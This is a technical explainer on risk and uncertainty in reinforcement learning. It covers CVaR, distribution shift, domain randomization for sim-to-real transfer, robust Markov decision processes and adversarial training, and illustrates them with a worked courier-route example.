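# Risk and Uncertainty in the Training of Reinforcement-Learning Agents

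## What risk and uncertainty mean for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total score. Engineers have used the method for board games, robots, energy storage and driving, and now also use it in training large language models.

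Ordinary training maximises average return. An agent with a good average can still do very badly now and then, and an agent that does well in its simulator can fail when people deploy it in a slightly different environment. Research on risk in reinforcement learning deals with both problems. Its methods often give up some average performance to have fewer disasters, so the definitions of "risk" and "better" matter a good deal.

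### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of environment states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

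A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in it is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of rewards, which works as long as episodes end. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over everything random in the episode. This objective is risk-neutral because it does not depend on how widely returns vary around their average.

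A small example shows the consequence. An agent picks the route for a courier, and the reward is −1 for every minute on the road, without discounting. Route A runs through back streets and always takes 30 minutes, so its return is always −30. Route B crosses a bridge. With probability 0.9 the bridge is clear and the return is −20; with probability 0.1 it is jammed and the return is −100. The average for route B is

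0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−100) = −28,

which beats −30, so risk-neutral training picks B. It would do the same if route B took exactly 28 minutes every day.

Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, built a test environment for the limiting case, where the options differ only in risk. At each of ten steps, the agent takes either a certain reward of 0.5 or a coin flip that pays 0.5 plus or minus some stake. Both options average 0.5 whatever the stake, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either.

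One could object that the reward is wrong, and that a parcel 70 minutes late should be penalised by more than 70 minutes. If the jam counted for anything worse than −120, the average for route B would drop below −30 and ordinary training would pick A. Rigter grants that large negative rewards create some sensitivity to bad outcomes. But he argues that they make reward functions even harder to design and obscure what the algorithm is optimising, especially where the original reward had a clear meaning. Here the original reward measures minutes on the road, and a penalty tuned until the agent behaved would have no such clear meaning.

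### Chance, ignorance and change

People use the word "risk" for at least three different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains however much the agent learns. Some of it comes from the environment. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of the video game Tetris, where no amount of practice makes the random shape of each new piece predictable. For the courier, it is the traffic jam on the bridge. Many policies also choose actions partly at random, and *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) counts this as a source of aleatoric uncertainty alongside rewards and transitions.

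Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses a biased coin to distinguish it from the randomness of outcomes. More flips give a better estimate of the probability of heads, but the next flip stays just as random. In the courier's case, ten trips over the bridge will all be clear with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and an agent that has seen only those ten trips could easily conclude that route B always takes 20 minutes. After a thousand trips, it will probably know the jam rate to within about two percentage points, but the next trip will still have a one-in-ten chance of a jam.

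The distinction is clear in theory but much less so inside a trained neural network. Prasad notes that the spread of returns a network predicts mixes both kinds of uncertainty, and that approximation error can produce a plausible spread that doesn't correspond to anything that actually happens.

Then there is the difference between training and deployment. Suppose the city closes a second bridge and jams on the first rise from one day in ten to three in ten. The average return of route B falls to −44, and the thousand earlier trips have only taught the agent the old rate very precisely. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five parts of the interaction that can change:

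- the distribution of starting states
- the way the environment's state turns into an observation, for example through a noisier camera
- the implementation of the policy, for example at lower numerical precision on cheaper hardware
- the transition dynamics, meaning the probabilities of the next state
- the reward mechanism

Their criterion for a shift is whether a rule that generates the data has changed. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule constantly produce new scenes, but this is not a shift. If the obstacles start to move two cells per step, or at random, the dynamics have shifted.

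In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) trained a risk-neutral agent to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart, then tested it with poles of length 0.2 to 0.8. Its performance dropped significantly, though only the pole's length had changed.

An agent's ability to cope with one kind of change is weak evidence that it can cope with others. In the experiments and benchmarks that Wibowo and colleagues examined, the ranking of methods depended on which part had shifted, and none of the published studies they mapped had tested a change in the observation mechanism or in the implementation of the policy. The distinction between ignorance and change also depends somewhat on how one classifies the problem. Rigter classifies an inaccurate simulator as epistemic uncertainty, which is reasonable if the designer knew that the simulator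 might be wrong and could say roughly how.

### Conditional value at risk

To take chance into account, an agent needs some number that describes the bad end of its returns. There are several such risk measures. The one that recent research uses most, according to Rigter, is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Line up the possible returns from worst to best, keep the worst fraction α, and average those. *R2L* (2025) writes this as an average of quantiles:

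CVaR at level α = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α,

where q(u) is the return that marks off the worst fraction u of episodes. At α = 1 nothing is left out and CVaR is the ordinary average. As α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst possible return.

For route B, the jams fill the worst tenth of outcomes. If α is at least 0.1, the remaining α − 0.1 consists of clear trips, so

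CVaR = [0.1 × (−100) + (α − 0.1) × (−20)] / α = −20 − 8/α.

That gives −28 at α = 1, −36 at α = 0.5, and −100 at α = 0.1 and below. Route A has a CVaR of −30 at every level. The two routes tie at α = 0.8, which is mild risk aversion because it leaves only the best fifth of outcomes out of the average. An agent with any lower α prefers A.

Many papers define CVaR with a shortcut, as the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) limits this definition to cases where no probability mass sits exactly at the quantile. Route B fails this condition because its returns take only discrete values. At α = 0.5 its quantile is −20 and every trip returns −20 or less, so the shortcut gives the plain average, −28, instead of the correct CVaR, −36. The paper also uses costs instead of rewards, so the bad tail in its formulas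 is the upper one.

### Risk aversion, robustness and safety constraints

A risk-averse agent, such as one that maximises CVaR at some α below 1, gives extra weight to bad outcomes when it evaluates a policy. A risk-seeking agent gives extra weight to good outcomes, and Rigter mentions that this may help with exploration.

Robustness concerns the model of the environment. The usual robust approach takes a set of plausible environments (the uncertainty set) and looks for the policy with the best average in the worst of them. Suppose the designer knows only that the jam probability p lies between 0.05 and 0.12. Route B's average is −20 − 80p, or −29.6 at worst, so the robust choice is still B. That agent is robust but not at all risk-averse, because it accepts an occasional terrible trip. Rigter considers this attitude natural when the agent will run the same policy many times, because the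 good and bad trips average out. His main objection to the robust approach is that it can be too cautious, giving up performance in the vast majority of cases to do better in a very unlikely one. If the set extends to p = 0.2, B's worst average is −36 and the robust choice becomes A, however improbable 0.2 is.

That −36 is also the CVaR of route B at α = 0.5. This follows from a result by Chow and colleagues, who proved that the CVaR of the return at level α equals the average return under the worst perturbation of the transition probabilities, provided the perturbation makes no sequence of events more than 1/α times as likely as before. At α = 0.5, an adversary may double the chance of a jam from 0.1 to 0.2, which brings the average to −36. A risk-averse agent therefore gains some robustness, but only to perturbations within this limit, which cannot introduce events that the original model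 ruled out.

The two precautions can also be combined. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2025) treats the agent's risk preference and the accuracy of its training model separately, accounts for both during training, and tests this on an investment portfolio. For the courier, combining a jam probability of up to 0.2 with α = 0.5 gives route B a value of −52.

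Under a safety constraint, the agent still maximises its average return, but only among policies that keep a separate quantity, called the cost, within a limit. Suppose the cost is 1 for any delivery that takes more than an hour and 0 otherwise. Route B has an average cost of 0.1 per trip, so it meets a limit of 0.15 and the agent takes it, regardless of how late the late parcels are. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to write such a limit, from a limit on the average cost to one that must hold with probability 1. Requiring zero late deliveries with probability 1 would leave only route A.

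*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a hybrid that applies CVaR to the cost. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of route B's cost is 0.2, because the worst half of its trips contains all the late ones. Route B therefore exceeds the limit of 0.15, although its average cost is within the limit.

### Three yardsticks

A claim that a method beats ordinary training can refer to any of three measurements. The first is nominal performance, the average return in the unperturbed environment the agent was designed for. The second is the lower tail, the return in the worst episodes in that same environment, for instance CVaR at a stated level. The third is performance in changed environments, which needs to be reported with what changed and by how much.

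| Measurement | Route A | Route B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, jam probability 0.1 (nominal) | −30 | −28 | B |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | −30 | −36 | A |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | −30 | −100 | A |
| Average, jam probability rises to 0.2 | −30 | −36 | A |
| Average, jam probability falls to 0.05 | −30 | −24 | B |
| Average, roadworks add 15 minutes to route A | −45 | −28 | B |

A method that teaches the agent to take route A is 2 minutes worse on nominal performance and 70 minutes better on the tail at α = 0.1. Both results are correct. In the rows for changed environments, the better method depends on the change. Route B keeps the better average only while the jam probability stays below 0.125, so a fairly small increase is enough to reverse the nominal result. But caution about the bridge does not protect against roadworks in the back streets, where an agent that had learned always to avoid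 B would do worse than an ordinary one.

The measures can be combined to cover both the tail of the return distribution and changes in the environment. Noorani and colleagues define a policy as robust if its return exceeds some threshold with at least a stated probability in every perturbed environment whose episodes stay within a stated distance of those in training. Whether a policy meets this definition can depend on the threshold, probability and distance chosen.

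### Where risk can enter training

One option is to change the environment and leave the agent's objective alone. A designer can vary the simulator from episode to episode, or add an adversary that makes it harder. The effect of varying the simulator depends on the range. If the jam probability varies evenly between 0 and 0.2 and the agent cannot see its value before setting out, the average is still 0.1, route B still averages −28, and a risk-neutral agent still takes it. If the range is 0.05 to 0.35, the average rises to 0.2 and the agent switches to A.

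Sensitivity to risk can also be built into the objective by replacing the average with CVaR or another risk measure. The environment stays the same, but at α = 0.5 the courier's agent switches to route A because its CVaR is −30, compared with −36 for the alternative.

Many agents also keep a value estimate, a running prediction of the return that will follow each action. This is usually a single number, such as −28 for route B. An agent can instead learn the whole distribution of returns, which for route B is −20 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, and compute the average or the CVaR at any level from it. These results are only as reliable as the learned distribution, which is the point of Prasad's warning about spreads that correspond to nothing in the environment.

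Finally, risk can enter through the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. In one method in Rigter's thesis, the agent maintains a probability distribution over possible Markov decision processes and maximises the CVaR of its return under that distribution. This penalises a policy both for randomness within the environment and for uncertainty about which environment it is. An agent that has seen ten trips over the bridge without a jam puts the jam probability at zero if it uses the observed frequency, and takes route B at every α. If it instead began by treating all jam probabilities as equally likely, it now puts the chance of a jam on the next trip at 1 in 12. Route B then has an average return of about −26.7, which is still better than A's, but its CVaR at α = 0.5 is about −33.3, so an agent that maximises CVaR at that level takes route A through the back streets.

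## Varying the simulator during training

Domain randomization is the usual name for varying the simulator from episode to episode. It is most common in robotics, where trial and error on a real machine is slow and can break it. It is meant to narrow the sim-to-real gap, the performance a policy loses when it moves from its simulator to the real machine.

### A new draw for every episode

The designer chooses simulator parameters that may be wrong, such as masses, friction, the delay between a command and its effect, or sensor noise, and gives each a range, usually around its measured value. At the start of every episode, the training program draws a value for each parameter from its range and normally keeps it until the episode ends. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the returns as usual.

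*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses a walking robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. The paper's standard randomization multiplied ground friction and the mass of each body part by factors between 0.6 and 1.4, and motor strength by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. It also delayed commands by up to 10 milliseconds, added sensor noise and pushed the robot at random. Training ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and used 10,000 updates of 98,304 steps each, for a total of nearly a billion steps, none of them on the real robot.

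Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, write the objective as

maximise over policies π: E[V(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from ν,

where ξ is the list of parameter values, ν is the distribution the designer chose, and V(π, ξ) is the policy's average return in the simulator with those values. There are two averages here, one over chance within a simulator and one over simulators, and the objective is risk-neutral about both. A policy that falls over in one simulator out of twenty can still win if it does well enough in the other nineteen.

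### Hedging and adapting

Suppose the courier's designer draws the jam probability p uniformly between 0 and 0.3. Route B's average, −20 − 80p, is then −32 over the draws, so an agent that cannot tell which p was drawn always takes route A, at −30. If the true value is the nominal 0.1, taking route A adds an average of 2 minutes per trip compared with route B.

Now give the agent a traffic report that reveals p before it sets out. It takes B whenever p is below 0.125 and A otherwise, for an average of

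(1/0.3) × [∫ (−20 − 80p) dp + 0.175 × (−30)] ≈ −27.9, with p running from 0 to 0.125.

At p = 0.1 this agent takes the bridge and loses nothing. The training distribution is the same in both cases, so the loss from hedging comes from what the agent cannot observe.

Many robots can infer their friction coefficients even though few can measure them directly. A delivery agent can likewise infer the jam probability p if each episode consists of twenty deliveries in the same city, with p fixed throughout, and the agent remembers its earlier trips. One simple rule is to take the bridge until the first jam and the back streets from then on. This averages about −29.4 per trip, better than either fixed route. The first trip over the bridge takes 2 minutes longer than route A on average, but the information it provides saves more time on later trips. After three trips without a jam, the expected jam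 probability has fallen from 0.15 to 0.124, just under the break-even point. With more deliveries per episode, a better rule could get closer to −27.9.

A policy with memory does something similar when it balances a robot. The same motor command moves a heavy leg less than a light one, so a few steps of experience contain information about the mass. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, recommends memory for inferring hidden quantities such as velocity or contact with the ground. Cha and colleagues' policies compress past observations into 24 numbers, which the controller receives along with its current readings.

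Fickinger and colleagues tighten a 2022 theoretical result by Chen and colleagues on randomizing uniformly over M candidate simulators. If the candidates are different enough to tell apart, the total loss over an episode of H steps, compared with the best policy for the real system, grows no faster than M³ log(MH). The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, as one would expect of an agent that identifies its environment early and then acts accordingly. But the M³ factor makes the bound a poor guide to practice when there are many candidates, and the result applies to policies that may use the whole history.

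### From rendered rooms to real balloons

The first well-known successes came from randomizing what the robot saw. In *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, Díez and Aznar (2026) trace the method in robotics to two works from 2017. Sadeghi and Levine trained a collision-avoidance policy for a small drone entirely on rendered images with heavily varied surfaces and lighting, and the drone then flew through real buildings. Tobin and colleagues popularized the same approach for robot arms. A year later, Tobin's group trained a grasping network only on made-up shapes. It succeeded in 92% of attempts on unseen realistic objects in simulation and 80% on a real robot, so randomization had narrowed the gap between simulation and reality but not closed it.

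In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Peng and colleagues varied the simulator's physics rather than its appearance. They trained a policy with recurrent memory to push a puck to a target with a simulated arm, changing masses, friction, damping and delays between episodes. The policy then worked on a real arm without further training. In 2019 OpenAI used a much larger version of the method to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The hand solved the hardest scrambles in about one in five attempts.

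Loon, an Alphabet company that flew internet balloons in the stratosphere, varied the wind in its training simulator. Its balloons could steer only by rising or sinking to a height where the wind blew the right way. Records of past winds are too coarse and too few to train on directly, so the team added random noise to them to give each simulated flight different, plausible winds. In 2020 the team reported that the learned controller had kept balloons near their stations over the Pacific better than Loon's previous controller.

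In 2021, Alphabet closed Loon and OpenAI disbanded its robotics team, but the method remained in use. Cha and colleagues call it the most widely adopted technique for moving policies from simulation to real robots. Much of the later work is about how to choose the ranges over which the simulator varies, which the early projects had mostly set by hand.

### Ranges that widen during training

OpenAI's hand was an exception. Its training began with a single simulator, and each parameter had its own range, initially of zero width. From time to time the program set one parameter to the edge of its range and measured how well the policy did. It widened the range by a step if performance exceeded an upper threshold and narrowed it if performance fell below a lower one. The program therefore introduced harder settings only once the policy could handle the current ones, and nobody had to guess the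 final width in advance.

Díez and Aznar distinguish this from active domain randomization, which searches for the parameter values that are most informative or most difficult for the current policy and trains on them. Lee warns that if the schedule widens the distribution faster than the agent learns, the agent can be left without useful feedback. He advises keeping some of the earlier, easier cases in training and checking that the final distribution covers deployment conditions.

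A simpler approach widens the ranges on a fixed schedule, regardless of performance. Xu and Tran (2026) used this approach in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* to train a controller for a cart that must swing a hanging pendulum upright. Their first controller, trained in one fixed simulator without noise, switched the motor voltage between extremes so violently that it broke a plastic wheel on the real cart within two seconds. They then smoothed the control signal and tried several kinds of randomization.

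The agent failed to learn the task when four parameters varied by up to 10% from the start of training, reaching the upright position in none of 100 simulated trials. When the ranges grew from zero to 10% over 500 episodes, it succeeded in all 100 trials without added noise and in 88 under the strongest disturbances. But this controller also failed on the real cart. The only controller that worked there was trained with three motor parameters varying by up to 5%, with the ranges growing over 100 episodes.

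It is hard to say why that version worked, because it differed from the four-parameter version in the number of parameters, the width of the ranges and the length of the schedule, and Xu and Tran never trained it without the schedule. They describe their evidence as limited. The clearest lesson may be that testing in simulation is not enough, since several controllers with high success rates in simulation could not swing up the real pendulum.

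### Ranges fitted to real data

A designer who has recordings from the real machine can estimate the ranges from them. This is offline domain randomization, the subject of the paper by Fickinger and colleagues. The recordings consist of transitions, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The method describes the unknown parameters by a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and chooses the μ and Σ that make the recordings most probable:

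maximise over μ, Σ: Σᵢ log E[P(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ; ξ)], with ξ drawn from N(μ, Σ),

where the Σᵢ at the front is a sum over recorded transitions. Policy training then draws its simulators from the fitted distribution. One algorithm of this kind, DROPO, gave better transfer on standard benchmarks than uniform ranges, according to Fickinger and colleagues, and needed no further trials on the real system.

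Their main theorem says that the estimate converges in probability to the true parameters, with zero spread, as the recordings grow. It assumes that:

- the real system is one of the simulators in the family
- the probabilities of next states are bounded and change continuously with the parameters
- the search covers a bounded region
- every recorded transition has at least some fixed minimum probability under every candidate distribution
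- no distribution except the true parameters with zero spread reproduces the real transition probabilities on the recorded states and actions

If the log-likelihood also changes at a limited rate as μ and Σ vary, the estimate converges almost surely, meaning that it converges to the truth with probability 1. Fickinger and colleagues concede that the minimum-probability assumption is strong, because it rules out common noise models such as the Gaussian, and they prove the first result under a weaker condition.

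The last assumption in the list fails for the courier. Recordings of trips through the back streets contain nothing about the bridge. Recordings of bridge trips are not enough either, because the formula scores each trip separately and the chance of a jam on a single trip depends only on the average of p. A city where p is 0.1 every day therefore fits the data exactly as well as one where p is 0.05 on half the days and 0.15 on the rest. Another of their theorems covers such cases, but it guarantees only that the estimate approaches the set of distributions that fit equally well.

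The theorem's zero spread means that, with enough data, the randomization disappears and the agent trains in a single, accurately measured simulator. That is the right outcome if ignorance was the only problem. But it does not prepare the agent for a joint that wears out later or a load that the robot did not carry during the recordings, so a designer who expects such changes has to add the spread back by hand.

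### How wide the ranges should be

Cha and colleagues trained their walking robot with three sets of ranges and measured how far its forward speed strayed from the commanded speed.

| Ranges | Mass and friction factors | Delay | Forward-velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | up to 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | up to 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | up to 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

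The wide ranges gave about a third more error than the reference ranges, which fits the usual account that an agent trained for every condition becomes cautious. The narrow ranges gave the most error, probably because the policies were trained in one physics simulator and tested in another, so even a test with nominal parameters differed from training. Sideways and turning errors hardly changed. All the ranges were widened or narrowed together, so the comparison cannot show which parameter mattered.

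In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a one-eighth-scale car on a 17-metre track. They multiplied simulator parameters by random factors with mean 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1, and ran each resulting policy for 20 laps. As the variation in tyre friction increased, lap times tended to rise and the car strayed less beyond the edge of the track, so choosing among the policies means weighing hundredths of a second per lap against safety.

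Varying mass, inertia, weight distribution and the other parameters along with friction made the cars slower and took them further off the track than varying friction alone. Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute this to the policy's lack of memory. Without memory, they argue, it could not identify which car it was driving, so it had to hedge like the courier and drive in a way that suited all of them. They did not train a policy with memory to check this explanation. They chose to vary only friction, with a standard deviation of 0.02. That policy's fastest clean lap took 5.561 seconds, compared with 5.847 for an expert human driver and 5.639 for a conventional controller that plans with a model of the car.

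For tasks that need precision, Lee advises measuring the important physics first, then randomizing only the uncertainty that remains. He adds that the sampled values should respect dependencies between parameters, because training on combinations that no real machine could have may teach the agent the wrong behavior.

### Which parameters to vary

For robots that work from camera images, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 10,000 trials on real arms to compare the factors. The policy was a large vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In the first set of experiments it learned by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations per task. Averaged over the five tasks, the real-world success rates were:

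| What varied in the simulated demonstrations | Real-world success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Distracting objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying geometry helped more than varying appearance. A robot that has seen only one table height can succeed by reaching to a memorised depth, and varying the wallpaper does not prevent this. Varying more factors also gave better results here, unlike in the racing study. However, the two studies varied different things, since an agent can see the height of a table but the racing policy could not observe its own inertia.

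Jin and colleagues also compared drawing random values once per episode with redrawing them at every frame. Redrawing the camera position at every frame raised average real-world success from 20.8% to 26.7%, and redrawing the background raised it from 15.4% to 21.0%. When the background changes at every frame, the policy can't rely on it and has to learn to ignore it. Redrawing the mass of a leg at every frame would make little sense, because the policy should infer that mass and use it.

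These figures come from imitation, and the results with reinforcement learning were somewhat different. Reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised a policy's success rate in real trials from 5.6% to 33.4%, and adding randomization brought it to 42.8%. In simulated tests with unfamiliar conditions, randomization raised success from 53.4% to 70.8%. In percentage points, the gain from randomization was about half as large on physical robots as in simulation.

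### Physics that no range contains

Randomization can only vary what the simulator models. In the racing study, a policy trained without a model of steering and motor lag averaged 6.79 seconds per lap, compared with 5.77 for the policy trained with one. Czechmanowski and colleagues conclude that randomization cannot fully make up for an inaccurate model.

In a more general argument, Cha and colleagues rewrite the robot's equations of motion so that every change of mass, friction or motor strength appears as an extra torque at the joints. Randomizing these parameters then amounts to training against a family of extra torques. The simulator's equations fix the form of these torques, so no choice of randomization ranges will cover a difference between simulator and robot that takes another form.

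Stretching the randomization ranges about 10% beyond those used in training reduced the share of simulated robots that completed a 20-second walk only from 94.1% to 89.5%. But with springs added to the joints, a feature the training simulator never had, two of the three policies trained with ordinary randomization fell over and the third stood still. On a real gym mat 6 cm thick, all of the policies trained this way fell.

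Cha and colleagues propose generating the extra torques with a small neural network that gets new random weights for each episode, so the disturbances can take forms that no simulator parameter would produce. All the policies they trained this way crossed the mat. The policies still walked with the springs, but at 0.36 m/s instead of the commanded 0.8 m/s.

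## Training against an adversary or a worst-case model

Domain randomization averages a policy's return over many simulators. In a robust Markov decision process only the worst model counts. The designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities, and the agent's problem is to

maximise over policies π: min R(π, P), with P ranging over 𝒫,

where R(π, P) is the average discounted return of policy π if the transition probabilities are P. Satia and Lave studied the problem as early as 1973. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) credits Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, with a more complete theory in 2005.

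For the courier, if 𝒫 contains every jam probability p from 0 to 0.2, route B's worst case is the −36 found earlier, at p = 0.2, so the agent chooses route A, which gives −30. If the bridge never jams, each trip then takes 10 minutes longer than it would by route B.

The benefit of training against a worst-case model depends on how the designer chose the set of possible models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes a simple result for sets estimated from data. If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, the policy achieves at least its computed worst-case return with probability at least 95%. With little data, though, a set that reliable has to be large, and the return under its worst model may be very low.

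### The robust Bellman equation

Checking every policy against every model is hopeless in all but tiny problems. For ordinary Markov decision processes, the way out is the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state (the average return from there on) in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The robust version adds a minimum:

v(s) = max over π, min over P in 𝒫: Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′)],

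where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. To solve it, start with any guess for v, compute the right-hand side for every state, use the results as the new guess and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring it below a hundredth of its initial size.

The recursion always converges, but the result is meaningful only if the adversary's choices in different states together form one model in 𝒫. Rectangularity guarantees this. A set is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities out of each state independently of its choices in other states. In an sa-rectangular set, it can also choose independently for each action.

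With an s-rectangular uncertainty set, finding the worst model for a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision process. The adversary's action in each state is a choice of transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's, so standard algorithms apply. Grand-Clément shows that if the set is also convex and compact, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

That policy may have to act at random. Suppose the back streets are shut and the courier must choose between two bridges. The adversary will close one of them, knowing the courier's policy but not the outcome of any coin toss. A courier that always takes the same bridge gets −100 in the worst case, while one that tosses a coin averages −60. With an sa-rectangular set the coin doesn't help, because the adversary can close whichever bridge the courier takes.

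Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Grand-Clément gives a proof in which the agent has no choices. It moves between the points of a network and earns 1 whenever it is at its starting point, while the adversary sets the probabilities of the moves. The probabilities of moving into each point must also add up to 1, so the adversary cannot set the probabilities at each point independently. With n points, the return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), which corresponds to one visit to the starting point every n steps. The adversary can reach this bound only if the network has a closed tour that visits every point exactly once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard.

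### What rectangularity costs

In practice, uncertainty is rarely independent across states. A floor has roughly one friction coefficient, but a rectangular uncertainty set lets the adversary make the floor slippery when a robot pushes off and sticky when it drags a foot.

Suppose the courier has another route, C, that crosses two bridges. It takes 15 minutes when both are clear, and each jam adds 40. Each bridge normally jams with probability 0.1, but roadworks have raised this to 0.2 at one of them, and the designer doesn't know which. Either way, the average is

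−15 − 40 × (0.1 + 0.2) = −27,

so C beats the back streets, at −30. To make the set rectangular, the designer has to let the two probabilities vary separately. The adversary then puts roadworks on both bridges, the average drops to −31, and the agent takes the back streets to avoid a situation that the designer knew to be impossible. In general, making a set rectangular can only add models to it, so the worst case gets worse or stays the same.

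An agent also can't benefit from experience against a rectangular adversary. By contrast, in a two-state example from Grand-Clément, a single unknown number p governs every move, so observing one move helps predict later ones. The best policy that uses only the current state loses 1/3 per step in the worst case. A policy that uses the result of one early move to decide whether to treat p as high or low loses at most 1/4 per step from the third step onward. The courier with twenty deliveries in the same city benefited from memory for the same reason.

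Dependence between states does not always change a policy's worst-case return. Suppose all the transition probabilities are known mixtures of a few unknown distributions that vary independently, and rewards do not depend on the next state. Grand-Clément proves that every policy then has the same worst-case return over the set of possible models as over its rectangular extension.

### Two networks trained in turn

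Each round of the robust recursion includes a minimisation for every state, which can be prohibitive in practice according to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023). A walking robot, whose joint angles vary continuously, does not even have a finite list of states. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact minimum with a second neural network that learns to disturb the first. Their method, known as RARL, works as follows:

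1. Give both networks random initial parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes in which both act at every time step, and update the agent to increase its return. Repeat this for a set number of updates.
3. Hold the agent fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary in the same way, with the agent's reward multiplied by −1 as its reward.
4. Go back to step 2 and continue until training converges.

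The adversary applies forces to chosen parts of the simulated body, such as a walker's feet. The method represents modelling errors as extra forces, much as Cha and colleagues did with extra torques. Pinto and colleagues considered it infeasible to list every parameter that might differ between simulator and reality, and learning the force avoids the need for such a list. A cap on the force determines how cautious the agent becomes, and a cap of zero gives ordinary training.

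The adversary found some fairly subtle tactics. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary pushed a tilted pole further over when the cart was still. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep it from falling. A push the other way would have been less effective because the cart could have recovered by slowing down.

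Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with ordinary training. In the unperturbed simulator, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on a two-legged runner, compared with 5,093 for the best ordinary policy, and 5,854 against 5,418 on a walker. It scored slightly worse on a one-legged hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and a swimmer (354 against 358). Training against an adversary therefore reduced the best policy's unperturbed performance little, if at all, on these tasks. RARL's average over all 50 policies was higher on all four tasks, and its policies also kept more of their return when the tests changed mass and friction.

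### How the two-player training fails

Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the agent from completing the task. An agent that falls within half a second in every episode can learn almost nothing about which of its actions were better. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, sampled 50,000 training steps of a simulated walker trained against an unrestricted adversary and found that the states were widely scattered and skewed towards a low torso and almost no forward speed.

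Something similar probably happened in the driving experiments of *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The variants of RARL did badly on both safety and efficiency, which the paper attributes to the adversary becoming too strong for the agent to recover. The best results came from a different training method that also gave the adversary a reward of its own, so it was no longer purely the agent's opponent. The resulting agent was more robust and more conservative than one trained alone.

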